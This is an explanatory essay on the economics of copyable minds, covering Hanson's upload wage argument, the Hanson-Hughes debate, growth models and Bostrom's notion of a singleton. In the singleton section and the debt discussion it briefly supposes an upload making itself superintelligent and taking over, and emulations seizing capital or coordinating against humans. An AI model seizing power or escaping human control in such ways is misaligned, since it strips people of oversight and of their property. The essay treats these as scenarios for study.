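# Competitive Economies of Copyable Minds: Wages, Firms, Growth and the Pull Toward a Single Controller

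## Copyable minds, competitive markets and the question of a single controller

In an economy of copyable minds, software does the work that people do now, and an owner can copy a trained worker as easily as any other file. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published an account of such an economy in 1994. He and others, including Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have since worked out what would happen to wages, firms, cities and growth. Their scenarios mostly assume that property law and trade survive the change, so the copies work for many rival owners. It is much less clear whether there would still be many owners over time. Easy copying would fill the labour market with workers, but it might also let one owner, or one mind and its copies, take over the whole market.

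### What a brain emulation is

The workers in the older scenarios are brain emulations, which Hanson calls "ems" and earlier writers called "uploads". An emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book of that name, Hanson lists three technologies that must become good enough before anyone can make one. Computers have to be cheap, fast and parallel. Scanners have to record a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, showing each cell's type, location and connections. Models have to describe how each type of cell receives signals, changes inside and sends signals on. A program that connects these models in the pattern shown by the scan should think and act like the person scanned.

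Emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of intelligence, which is much of its appeal. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) argues that a full record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change would be enough, even if the builders never learned why a given patch of cortex is laid out as it is. Hanson made much the same point to the science writer Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, saying that engineers must know how each cell type processes signals but don't need to know why the whole brain works.

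The local rules are harder to get than this suggests. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) describes the crudest working case, a 2024 model of a fruit fly's brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. They gave every neuron the same threshold and timing, read the strength of each connection off the wiring map, and multiplied all the strengths by one constant found by trial and error. The model still displayed simple behaviours. But a wiring map lacks the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell, and it doesn't show how the brain rewires itself as it learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 assessment, treats this last gap as the critical one. An emulation without rules for learning might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. If the rules were slightly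 wrong, it would probably drift from the original as a person does under long exposure to a drug, still recognisable but with a different temperament. The first emulation would be useless as an employee and the second would be risky, so the economic scenarios all assume that someone has solved the problem.

Developers who build an AI by training, rather than by emulating a brain, start with a network that resembles nobody's brain and adjust it over a vast number of examples until its outputs are good. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains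 far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so the model would not be a copy of the diarist, though it could still work well as an AI.

The distinction led to a public dispute in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed under the direction of a brain model built from real fly wiring, and viral posts called it the first upload of an animal. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described a work in progress. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the walking and grooming were routines in the body software, which the brain model only switched on. The foundation wants the internal activity to match that of a living fly, and wants an "upload" to carry the memories of an individual. An employer could settle for good results across the whole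 job, including in unexpected situations. An emulation gives the employer a known person, with that person's skills, habits and loyalties, which is why Hanson could apply ordinary social science to a world of emulations, whereas a trained AI has whatever dispositions its training produced. Since both are files, the term *copyable worker* covers any emulation or human-level AI that an owner can duplicate with its skills intact.

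As of late 2026, emulations remain far off, while trained AI systems are already in use. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest brain map finished so far, which covers about 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly. A human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain write that modelling it "remains out of reach". Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded the individual activity of more than 90 percent of the neurons at once, not even the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, no existing model has all the components that an emulation would need. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, with an error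 of 20 to 50 years. In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covered a newer project for a "digital twin" of the human brain. The project will spend five years collecting data to train its model, and its feasibility is in doubt. Trained AI systems already work as copyable agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hanson had expected emulations to come first.

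### Copying, speed, saving and deletion

The economics depend on four things that an owner can do with a file but no employer can do with a person. The most important is copying. The web page for Hanson's book, *The Age of Em*, describes training an emulation for a job and then copying it a million times. The training cost, spread over a million workers, adds almost nothing to the price of each. All the copies descended from one original mind form a *clan*. Buyers will want copies of whoever does the job best, so a few clans could fill an occupation that now employs millions of people. Few people would have to agree to be copied. In *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion in an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, one participant observed that someone in any large population will consent to copying with almost no assurance about what happens to the copies.

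An emulation's speed depends on its hardware, so an owner can buy more computing power and get several days' thinking done in one. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful even if it runs faster or slower than the original brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the maximum at about five times human speed.

An owner can also store a snapshot of a mind, a *saved state*, and start new copies from it whenever they are useful, though the snapshot can be stolen. Sandberg and Bostrom mention back-up copies as a kind of digital immortality. An employer would use them for something more mundane, saving a worker who is trained, rested and keen, and starting from that state every morning.

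Because copies can be deleted, firms can buy their labour by the hour. A company might start a thousand copies for an afternoon's rush and delete them in the evening, with no severance pay and no idle staff. If the saved state survives, deletion destroys only the afternoon's memories. Philosophers dispute whether this counts as death. The copies' own beliefs matter more for the economics, because workers who expect to die at the end of a shift may not work as hard.

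### Wages, subsistence and Malthusian growth

Most of the scenarios put these workers into a competitive market, where there are so many buyers and sellers that none can change the price alone. An employer keeps hiring as long as one more worker brings in at least the wage. The *marginal product* of labour is what that worker adds to output when machines, land and everything else stay the same, and it usually shrinks as the staff grows. A tenth translator in an office may add $400 a day, an eleventh $350 and a twelfth $300, so at a wage of $350 the office stops at eleven. Across the market, the wage settles at what the last worker adds.

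Write MP(L) for the marginal product when L workers are at work, and c for the cost of keeping one of them running. With human beings L changes slowly, since a new worker takes some twenty years to raise and teach, and the wage can stay far above bare survival for generations. With copyable workers anyone who sees a wage above c can profit by starting another copy. L rises, MP(L) falls, and the copying stops only where

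MP(L) = c.

The wage at that point is a *subsistence wage*, which just covers what a worker needs to keep running. For an emulation, that is mainly hardware, energy and cooling. This is the core of Hanson's 1994 argument.

The argument does not establish that c is small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, each hour of thought would cost $4,000 to $16,000, which is too much to threaten human workers. Computing would have to become hundreds of times cheaper before an emulation economy could develop.

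If it does, low wages need not mean a poor economy. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary for the same reading group, describes what Bostrom expects if substitutes for human labour are cheap and arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are strong. Human wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a human body needs. Capital earns all of a very large income, so people who own some become very rich and the others depend on charity or redistribution. The summary also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who disagrees. He holds that smart machines will always complement somebody, and that rich patients, for example, will still pay people to coach and comfort them. He may be right about services in which the customer wants a human being. Elsewhere, his appeal to comparative advantage shows only that some trade remains worthwhile, not that humans would earn enough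 from it to live on.

Malthusian growth, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, also drives incomes down to subsistence. Population grows as long as income exceeds subsistence, until resources are divided among so many people that the excess is gone. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, describes most of human history in roughly these terms, with the typical family able to bring up only two children. Industrial countries escaped because output grew faster than population. Software minds could bring back subsistence incomes, since their population can double as fast as factories can make computers. Even if most minds made no copies, a few that made many would soon account for nearly the whole population. Expansion into space would only delay the return to subsistence. As one member of the reading group pointed out, the volume settlers can reach grows at most as the cube of time, and exponential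 growth eventually overtakes that.

According to the summary, Bostrom's solution is for each new mind to receive its resources from its parents rather than from a common pool. That would protect incomes but not wages, because a well-endowed copy would live on its capital while its labour still earned only c. A limit on copying would protect both, but owners who kept to it would lose the market to owners who didn't. The limit would therefore have to bind everyone, and someone would have to be strong enough to enforce it.

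### Multipolar worlds and singletons

An enforcer with that reach would come close to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a *singleton*, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom's singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A *multipolar* world has several independent centres of power, none able to control the rest.

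Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, and an upload that has made itself superintelligent and taken over. Even a moral code could create a singleton. If the code tells its followers to favour one another, and enough people follow it and can detect cheats, everyone else gains by joining. If it prescribes enough of their behaviour, the world then acts as one agent even though nobody rules it. People inside a singleton may still pursue any number of separate aims, as citizens of a liberal state do.

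The number of owners does not determine whether a world is multipolar. A firm that owns nine-tenths of the world's computers is not a singleton if courts outside its control can break it up. But ten million small traders live under a singleton if one authority enforces their contracts everywhere and can suppress any rival. A scenario that assumes strong property rights therefore needs an explanation of who enforces them. Enforcement by many states depends on peace between them, while under a single enforcer, competition continues only as long as that enforcer allows it.

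*Consolidation* is the change from many independent owners to one coordinated system, whether by growth, merger, treaty or force. All the scenarios raise the question of which assumptions keep copyable workers in many competing hands and which would allow consolidation. Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the historical progression from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies, and to better surveillance and lie detection, though he grants that cryptography may work the other way. The historical trend is weak evidence, since it would look the same so far if it were going to stop at three or four great powers. His account of the stakes is more persuasive. A singleton could stop arms races, a ruinous scramble for space, and the evolutionary pressure behind Malthusian growth. But if it went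 bad, no neighbour would be left to overtake it, take in its refugees or show its subjects something better, and it might last forever.

Control could also consolidate without conquest. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds whose claims to resources and influence could be stronger than any human's. A member of the reading group raised a related political problem. Many people believe that everyone should have a vote, that almost everyone may reproduce, and that nobody should be able to buy an election. It will be hard to keep all three principles if a mind can reproduce instantly by paying for hardware.

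## The 1994 upload scenario: how copying sets wages

The rule that copying continues until a worker's marginal product equals her running cost assumes that a mind wants to copy itself and that somebody will pay for the hardware. Hanson (1994) addressed both assumptions in *If Uploads Come First*. He expected emulations to come before human-level AI, so human labour would still be valuable when the first ones arrived. He then asked how one of them would respond to an offer.

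### The lawyer's decision

The emulation in Hanson's example is a contract lawyer, and somebody has offered to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, she doesn't care either way about having more people like herself around. She would keep her painting, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which he turns into a question of income. The copy's wages, plus the interest on any wealth it starts with, have to cover some minimum standard of living. If w is the yearly wage, E the copy's starting wealth, r the interest rate and m the minimum income, she agrees when

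w + rE ≥ m.

E can be negative. If contract lawyers earn well above m, a lender can lend the copy the price of its computer, and the copy can pay the interest and still have enough to live on. Suppose, for illustration, that the wage is $60,000, the minimum is $10,000, and the computer costs $200,000 at 10 percent interest. After paying $20,000 a year in interest, the copy has $40,000 left, four times the minimum the lawyer asked for. Only the lender needs savings, so copying can go as fast as lenders find it profitable.

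Hanson then considers how the lawyer feels about being copied. She may like the company of her copies but dislike competing with them. These feelings raise or lower the expected income she requires, but she will still agree to more copies until the wage falls to that minimum. Clients then have no reason to pay anyone else more. Even if most emulations refused to be copied, wages in contract law would fall to about the lowest that any willing lawyer accepts. Many of the old lawyers would lose their jobs, although there would be more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one woman. A footnote adds that there must be enough willing copiers that they can't conspire to keep their wages high.

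Emulations would take longer to displace workers in some trades. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to be safe for longer than programmers. A thousand people who think alike may also do badly at creative work, though standard workers might have an advantage in contract law, because clients would know what to expect. A trade in which no emulation has experience isn't safe, because lenders will finance copies to learn it if its wage covers the cost of learning.

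### Hardware, training and a second competitor

Hanson later gave a fuller account of the wage in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* It has to cover the rent and running cost of the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive minds to compete for the job. He divides the training cost by the number of trained copies. To get an hourly wage, one also has to divide by the hours each copy works:

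wage = h + T / (N × H) + p,

where h is the hourly cost of hardware, T the cost of training one mind, N the number of trained copies, H the working hours of each, and p the extra payoff.

The hourly cost of a skill depends heavily on N, as some invented figures show. If hardware costs $2 an hour, training costs $1 million and each copy works 5,000 hours, then 10 copies spread the training cost over 50,000 hours, which adds $20 an hour. With 10,000 copies, training adds only 2 cents an hour. Leaving p aside, the same skill costs $22 an hour in the small trade and $2.02 in the large one.

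The payoff p matters because clans can't recover training money by competing on price alone. If two clans have both trained lawyers, each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above $2, so neither recovers the $1 million it spent on training. A clan that foresees this will stay out unless it expects some margin. Two clans that split the small trade would together have to recover $2 million over the same 50,000 hours, or $40 an hour, compared with 4 cents an hour in the large trade. A second competitor therefore adds almost nothing to the hourly cost in a mass occupation, while a narrow specialism may support only one clan, which can then charge well above cost.

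How far wages fall therefore depends on entry. When a correspondent on a mailing list suggested that copied labour should cost about as much as its hardware and energy, Hanson (2000) agreed, "once there is enough competitive entry". In *The Age of Em*, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and developers know 1,000 useful tweaks to a mind. A critic writing on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, thought Hanson's own principles implied lower wages, equal to hardware cost. The formula supports the critic for mass occupations but allows higher wages in small ones, where training costs are still substantial.

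The formula has no term for talent. In a passage of the book quoted in economist Bryan Caplan's Econlib review, Hanson explains that a clan can supply brilliant workers as easily as dull ones, so today's wage premiums for being clever or healthy should mostly disappear. If firms today hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive, an emulation economy would have more lawyers and fewer janitors.

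### Which values spread

Hanson expected the lawyer's minimum to fall over time. Few people today who would make productive emulations would work for bare subsistence, so if values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling while life was still fairly comfortable. But as wages drop, only capable minds that will work for little and value life even when it is hard keep making copies. A copy inherits that outlook intact, whereas a child may not. Hanson therefore expected the values of a few of the first emulations to dominate.

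Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, who are the most likely to repay a loan. They might also try to change people's values with the equivalent of drugs or torture, restarting each experiment from the same saved state. Hanson didn't advocate this, and he suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

Hanson argued that this kind of selection favours lineages that earn the highest long-run financial return on everything they pay for, including copies, training and rest. A lineage that makes copies simply because it likes having them will be numerous for a while, but it spends money that its rivals put into skills or sound investments. If it starts with five times a rival's wealth, but its wealth grows at 5 percent a year while the rival's grows at 10, the rival catches up in about 35 years and can then outbid it for hardware. Minds that are reluctant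 to copy themselves also lose ground, because they pass up profitable investments. Emulations would give up luxuries that don't make them more productive, but they wouldn't become as poor as possible. Children would be rare, since raising one is expensive and copying a trained adult is cheap.

Hanson also expected attitudes to death to change. He imagined a copy being offered a venture that might pay very well but would probably fail, leaving the copy unable to pay for its hardware and "evicted" from it. Many people would regard that as dying and refuse to take part. Others would see it as not much worse than being too drunk at a party to remember it. He expected selection to favour the second group.

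In the io9 interview, Hanson compared a worker who works eight hours and rests for sixteen with a copy who works eight hours and ends. The first occupies its hardware for three hours for every hour of work. If hardware costs $2 an hour, an hour of the first worker's labour costs $6 in hardware, and an hour of the short-lived copy's costs $2. A clan whose members don't mind ending can therefore undercut the others' wages by two-thirds. Nobody knows how real people would feel about ending this way. Hanson's argument holds even if only some would be untroubled, because those are the ones who would be copied, provided they remain untroubled when the eight hours are up.

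### Who grows richer

Wages would fall for human workers too, but Hanson argued that almost everyone could still gain, because an emulation economy would produce far more and people could earn income from owning its hardware, buildings and companies, and the loans that financed the copies. If most people owned a little of each, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and if a large part of emulations' wages went to repay those loans, people's other income would rise by more than their wages fell. They could stop working and still get richer. Caplan restated this as good news for biological humans in another post for Econlib (2016), arguing that robots would dominate them no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders.

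The comparison is comforting only for people who hold shares. Take a household that earns $50,000 in wages and $5,000 from its investments. If the wages disappear, its investment income has to rise elevenfold to make up the loss, and a household with no investments never recovers its income. In 1994 Hanson proposed that people sell fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds while those wages were still worth something. He also thought that if voters forced politicians to act, taxing emulations and compensating the losers would be better than banning copying.

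If politicians delayed emulation, the gains would be less equal. Hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first emulations would start out with very low copying costs and a long lead in experience. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job.

Human income in this scenario also depends on emulations paying their debts. Hanson suggested refusing loans to any copy whose clan included a defaulter, or lending to the clan as a whole. He answered the worry that emulations might seize the capital by saying that short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but don't, partly because blond people might be next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. He concluded that the safest policy was to let emulations live, trade and borrow alongside everyone else, and that treating them as property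 would be especially unwise. The analogy is weakest on coordination, which might be much easier for copies of one mind, as Shulman later argued.

### The Hanson-Hughes debate

The bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. Hanson found the passage in 2006 and replied on a mailing list, and a journal published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes believed that Hanson welcomed a world of mass unemployment and had no interest in softening it. Hanson replied that he was forecasting. Economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest, and add policies later, so his silence about a policy did not mean he opposed it. He was right about the method, but Hughes had some grounds for suspicion, because the essay's abstract recommends accepting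 emulations, "or at worse taxing them".

Hughes wanted redistribution from rich to poor, with a guaranteed basic income. Hanson asked him several times who the poor were. People in this world fall into eight classes, since they may be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied often or seldom. A clan with a million members on subsistence wages looks like a million poor people if one counts copies, but may be among the richest families alive if one counts clans. Humans would have higher incomes than emulations but would also need far more to survive. Hughes first answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely". He then granted that the question was a serious problem and wondered whether a legislature might need two chambers, one for personalities and one for bodies.

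Hanson was tentatively inclined to treat copies as separate people and to give less weight to humans' higher needs if they had refused to become emulations. That would save taxpayers some money, but it comes close to making help conditional on giving up one's body.

They also disagreed about people who don't exist yet. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so a limit on copying wrongs nobody. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living is good, and that any policy to raise wages should be judged partly by the copies it prevents. Someone who agrees with Hughes will prefer a few well-paid emulations to a vast number of poor ones, but someone who agrees with Hanson may not, even if the wage forecast is right.

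### What could keep wages up

Hughes pointed out that governments already raise wages by law. He suggested minimum wages, collective bargaining, a maximum working week, and a rule that emulations spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on themselves. Hanson replied with an example in which an emulation costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers could hire them for $1 million, or he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, and the copies wouldn't report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product required. Hanson doubted that any regulation could hold wages above ten times their market level.

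Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* makes a darker version of the point, drawing on Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom. A landlord gains nothing by enslaving a man whose free wage would barely feed him. Russian lords tied peasants to the land when new territory threatened to push wages up. By the same reasoning, a legal minimum wage far above what an upload costs to run would make it profitable to copy workers against their will and hide them.

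Hughes thought that enforcement would get cheaper along with everything else, as it does when cameras replace traffic police. How easily emulations could be hidden depends on how much hardware they need. If each needs thousands of advanced chips, as a recent estimate suggests, 10,000 emulations would need tens of millions and be very hard to hide. Emulations cheap enough to flood the labour market would be easier to hide, though their power use and cooling might still give them away. The two men agreed that a wage floor would need global governance, and in his closing remarks Hughes pointed to Bostrom's singleton as the kind of institution that could provide it.

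The copiers could also raise wages without a government by agreeing among themselves to limit copying. Suppose the hourly wage in contract law is $60, less one cent for every hundred lawyers at work, and that a copy will work for as little as $5. Rival clans go on copying until 550,000 lawyers earn $5 each. A single clan that supplied the whole trade would stop at 275,000, where the wage is $32.50, because beyond that point the other copies would lose more pay than each new copy earned above its $5. Hanson expected some clans to centralise their decisions about copying for this reason. His prediction of low wages therefore depends on each trade having several clans that do not collude. A cartel would be hard to maintain if a thousand clans could enter, but much easier with the few dozen that he thought might result from delay. Wages would then be higher because the market had fewer independent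 sellers.

### Wages when AI can do all work

Hanson recalled in his closing remarks that he had tried some formal modelling in this area and found that economists had little interest in it. They do now, though they write about AI in general and seldom about emulations. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which either people or computing power can do any kind of work, at some finite cost in computing. In the long run a worker earns

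wage = A × (computing power needed to replace the worker),

where A is what one unit of computing adds to output. It is close to Hanson's result, with the hardware cost now acting as a ceiling on what a human can earn. Even work that people keep to themselves pays less than this, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

Labour's share of income falls to zero in Restrepo's model, whereas Hanson expects the share going to wages to rise. They differ mostly because they classify the same income differently. In Hanson's scenario, an emulation earns a wage and pays much of it to whoever owns its hardware or its debt. Restrepo's AI systems earn nothing, so the owners of computing power collect that money directly.

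In the model, total human wages never fall below their level before AI. The proof uses a hypothetical group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AI and produce as they did before. If they were more productive there than outside, competition would already have led to that arrangement, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. The argument applies to workers as a group, so wages in individual trades can still fall sharply. It also requires that labour and computing power be the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, workers in the zone have to bid against the AI economy for them.

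Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, find the benefit to workers much less certain. They point to scarce materials such as rare earths, and to the fact that a comparison with a world without AI doesn't show whether workers will gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the value of what they produce if AI owners acquired overwhelming political power.

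*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) sets out the range of possible outcomes most clearly. If machines substitute perfectly for people and nothing else is scarce, output is AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B their productivities. Each worker adds B however many machines there are, so the wage stays the same while labour's share of income, BL/(AK + BL), shrinks towards zero as machines accumulate. If machines are slightly worse substitutes, people complement them and wages rise. But if production also needs fixed natural resources that earn a constant share of income, and technical progress improves only the machines, perfect substitution makes wages fall.

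If resources take 5 percent of income, roughly the most that Trammell and Korinek think they take today, the dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 20. At that elasticity, firms would change their ratio of machines to people by 20 percent when the relative cost changed by 1 percent. Today's elasticity is no higher than one. But an emulation can do whatever the person it was copied from can do, at least at a desk, so Hanson's scenario is at the unfavourable end of the range.

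Trammell and Korinek, like Cowen, think people might still pay for a human to do some work, such as childcare, sport or religious services, and they note that spending on horses has not fallen to zero since cars arrived. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages collapse once machines can do every task, but that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as priests and judges. Slower automation can also help workers, but the amount of lost output grows over time.

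Recent wage growth is a poor guide to wages once minds can be copied. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise pay there. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in that share. Production still required people to work with the machines during those years. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages also rise in the early stages of automation, but then fall as machines take over most of the remaining tasks.

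The fall in wages would also make it harder to become an owner. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive near full automation if technology makes the remaining human work productive enough, or if capital accumulates fast enough. Where neither happens, workers lose the wages they would have saved from. In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify, or failing that to save more, but they can do this only while their work still pays.

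## Hanson's growth model: from sixteen-year to eighteen-month doublings

Once people's work stopped paying, how well they could live on their shares would depend on how fast the economy grew. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson added machines that can do human jobs, whether emulations or other AI, to a standard growth model to study the effect on output and wages. Under assumptions he considered conservative, world output in the model doubles every 16 years before such machines are affordable and every 18 months afterwards.

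### Output, labour and the price of computers

In the model, yearly output Y depends on the general level of technology A and on three inputs:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ.

L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories and roads to education. The exponents measure how much each input matters, so 1 percent more labour raises output by α percent. Hanson's values are α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. They add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only about 70 percent. Growth theorists more often assume that output would at least double. Hanson assumed a smaller increase so that growth in the model could settle at a steady rate instead of accelerating without limit.

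Labour is L = H + U, where H is the number of human workers and U the number of machines that can replace them. A computer of either kind costs P, and P falls steadily. Anyone who buys one has to earn back the interest on the purchase and also the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. If a computer costs $1,000, the interest rate is 10 percent and prices fall at 35 percent a year, it must earn about $450 a year at first. With interest rate I and rate of price decline p,

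required earnings = (I + p) × P.

While P is high, a machine worker can't earn (I + p) × P at the going wage, so nobody builds one. Once that amount falls to the wage, investors build machine workers until an extra one just pays for itself. From then on, a human in the same job also earns (I + p) × P. Copying sets the wage much as it did in Hanson's 1994 essay, except that in this model the cost of a machine worker falls every year.

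The growth rate follows in a few steps. If interest rates are steady, K grows as fast as output. Computers multiply faster, at the growth rate of output plus p, because investors buy more of whatever is getting cheaper. Before machine workers arrive, labour grows only with the human population. Writing g for the growth of output, a for the growth of general technology and n for population growth, this gives

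before: g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

Afterwards labour multiplies like any other use of computers, so α joins γ:

after: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ).

Hanson set a at 1 percent and n at 1.5 percent, and had computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 34.7 percent. The two cases are then

before: (0.0100 + 0.0038 + 0.0069) / 0.48 = 4.3 percent a year,

after: (0.0100 + 0.0936) / 0.23 = 45 percent a year.

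The numerator grows fivefold because labour, which has a weight of a quarter, now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The denominator roughly halves because the economy can use its own output to make more workers. Together, these changes make growth about ten times faster.

Most of this depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If p is zero, the second formula gives 4.3 percent, the same growth as before the machines arrived. Hanson's figure has held up well so far. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI chips still double in computing power per dollar about every two years. The result also depends on the exponents. When Hanson raised all three by a fifth and lowered a to keep growth before the transition unchanged, the later doubling time fell from 18 months to less than six.

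### Falling wages and multiplying workers

Before the transition, wages in the model rise with output per person at 2.8 percent a year, doubling in about 25 years. Afterwards, they fall with the price of computers, halving every two years.

The number of machine workers grows at g + p, or about 80 percent a year, and doubles roughly every ten months. Since output takes 18 months to double, output per worker halves every two years, just as wages do. Computing alone can plausibly grow this fast. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. They also estimate that this capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. But information-processing equipment still takes less than 2 percent of American output. A small sector can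 grow this fast by drawing on the rest of the economy, but Hanson's machine workers would have to keep growing this fast after becoming most of the workforce.

As in the 1994 essay, owners can still gain. If people hold a fixed fraction of all capital, their income from it grows 45 percent a year.

### Human-only jobs, learning by doing and gradual automation

In one of several variations Hanson tried, customers insist on humans for some services, perhaps for status, and labour's exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.05 rather than to zero. Output then doubles every 27 months. Human wages rise with output, because the same number of people share a fixed fraction of a rapidly growing total.

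Growth in the model speeds up most with *learning by doing*, in which technology improves with experience. Hanson assumed that general technology gets about 17 percent better each time total past output doubles, and that computers get about 46 percent cheaper each time their total past use doubles. These rates reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. But if machines take over just enough human work to lower labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls to 13 months, compared with 14 years under fixed rates of technical progress. At 0.24, growth no longer has a steady rate and keeps accelerating.

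*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticizes later growth models as a poor basis for forecasts because a change of 0.001 separates fast growth from unlimited acceleration. In these models, output eventually levels off if returns to capital are slightly too low and grows to infinity if they are slightly too high. The criticism also applies to Hanson's learning-by-doing case, but not to his main one, which has strongly diminishing returns and takes the pace of technical progress as given. He kept to the main case so that nobody could attribute his results to peculiar features of the model.

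The basic model also assumes that machines become able to do every human job at once. In a more realistic version, Hanson ranked jobs by people's advantage over computers. Computers do the jobs below some border, people do the rest, and the border moves up as computers get cheaper. Every job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that takes one person's work raises the value of everyone else's. Human wages can therefore rise for a long time before the same process makes them fall.

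The change can be quick. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as great in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years, while output per person more than doubles. But a human worker earns what a computer would earn in the border job, multiplied by the human advantage there. Over the four years, the computer's earnings fall to a quarter of their earlier level and the advantage triples, so wages fall by about a quarter. Wages can keep growing if the human advantage has no upper limit in the hardest jobs and rises steeply enough. That could be true of some future AI, but emulations would leave no such jobs except where customers want a human.

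### From eighteen months to a few weeks

In *The Age of Em*, the emulation economy doubles about every month, more than ten times as fast as in the 2001 model. Hanson based the shorter doubling time mainly on past economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He found that three eras of steady growth described the estimates well, and added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier era.

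| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

If the next era is faster by one of the same three factors, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's later essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, uses rounder numbers. It says growth sped up 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, so a similar change would shorten today's doubling time of about 15 years to "somewhere from a week to a month". However, dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. A week to a month fits the 6.3 years in the table better, but the curve was still approaching that rate, and the world economy has never grown so fast. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial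 Revolution, Hanson thought output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a million-fold over the next two years.

The data can't support such precise estimates. Hanson also fitted a sum of four simple exponentials with the same number of adjustable parameters. Its squared error was only slightly larger, but it implied a next doubling time of 18 days to four years. His own forecasts also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998), he expected one month to four years, while his later abstract says that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. For the time before 10,000 BC, he had replaced older guesses with just two population estimates, one inferred from genetic evidence. Output for most of the series also comes from population figures, on the assumption that people lived near subsistence.

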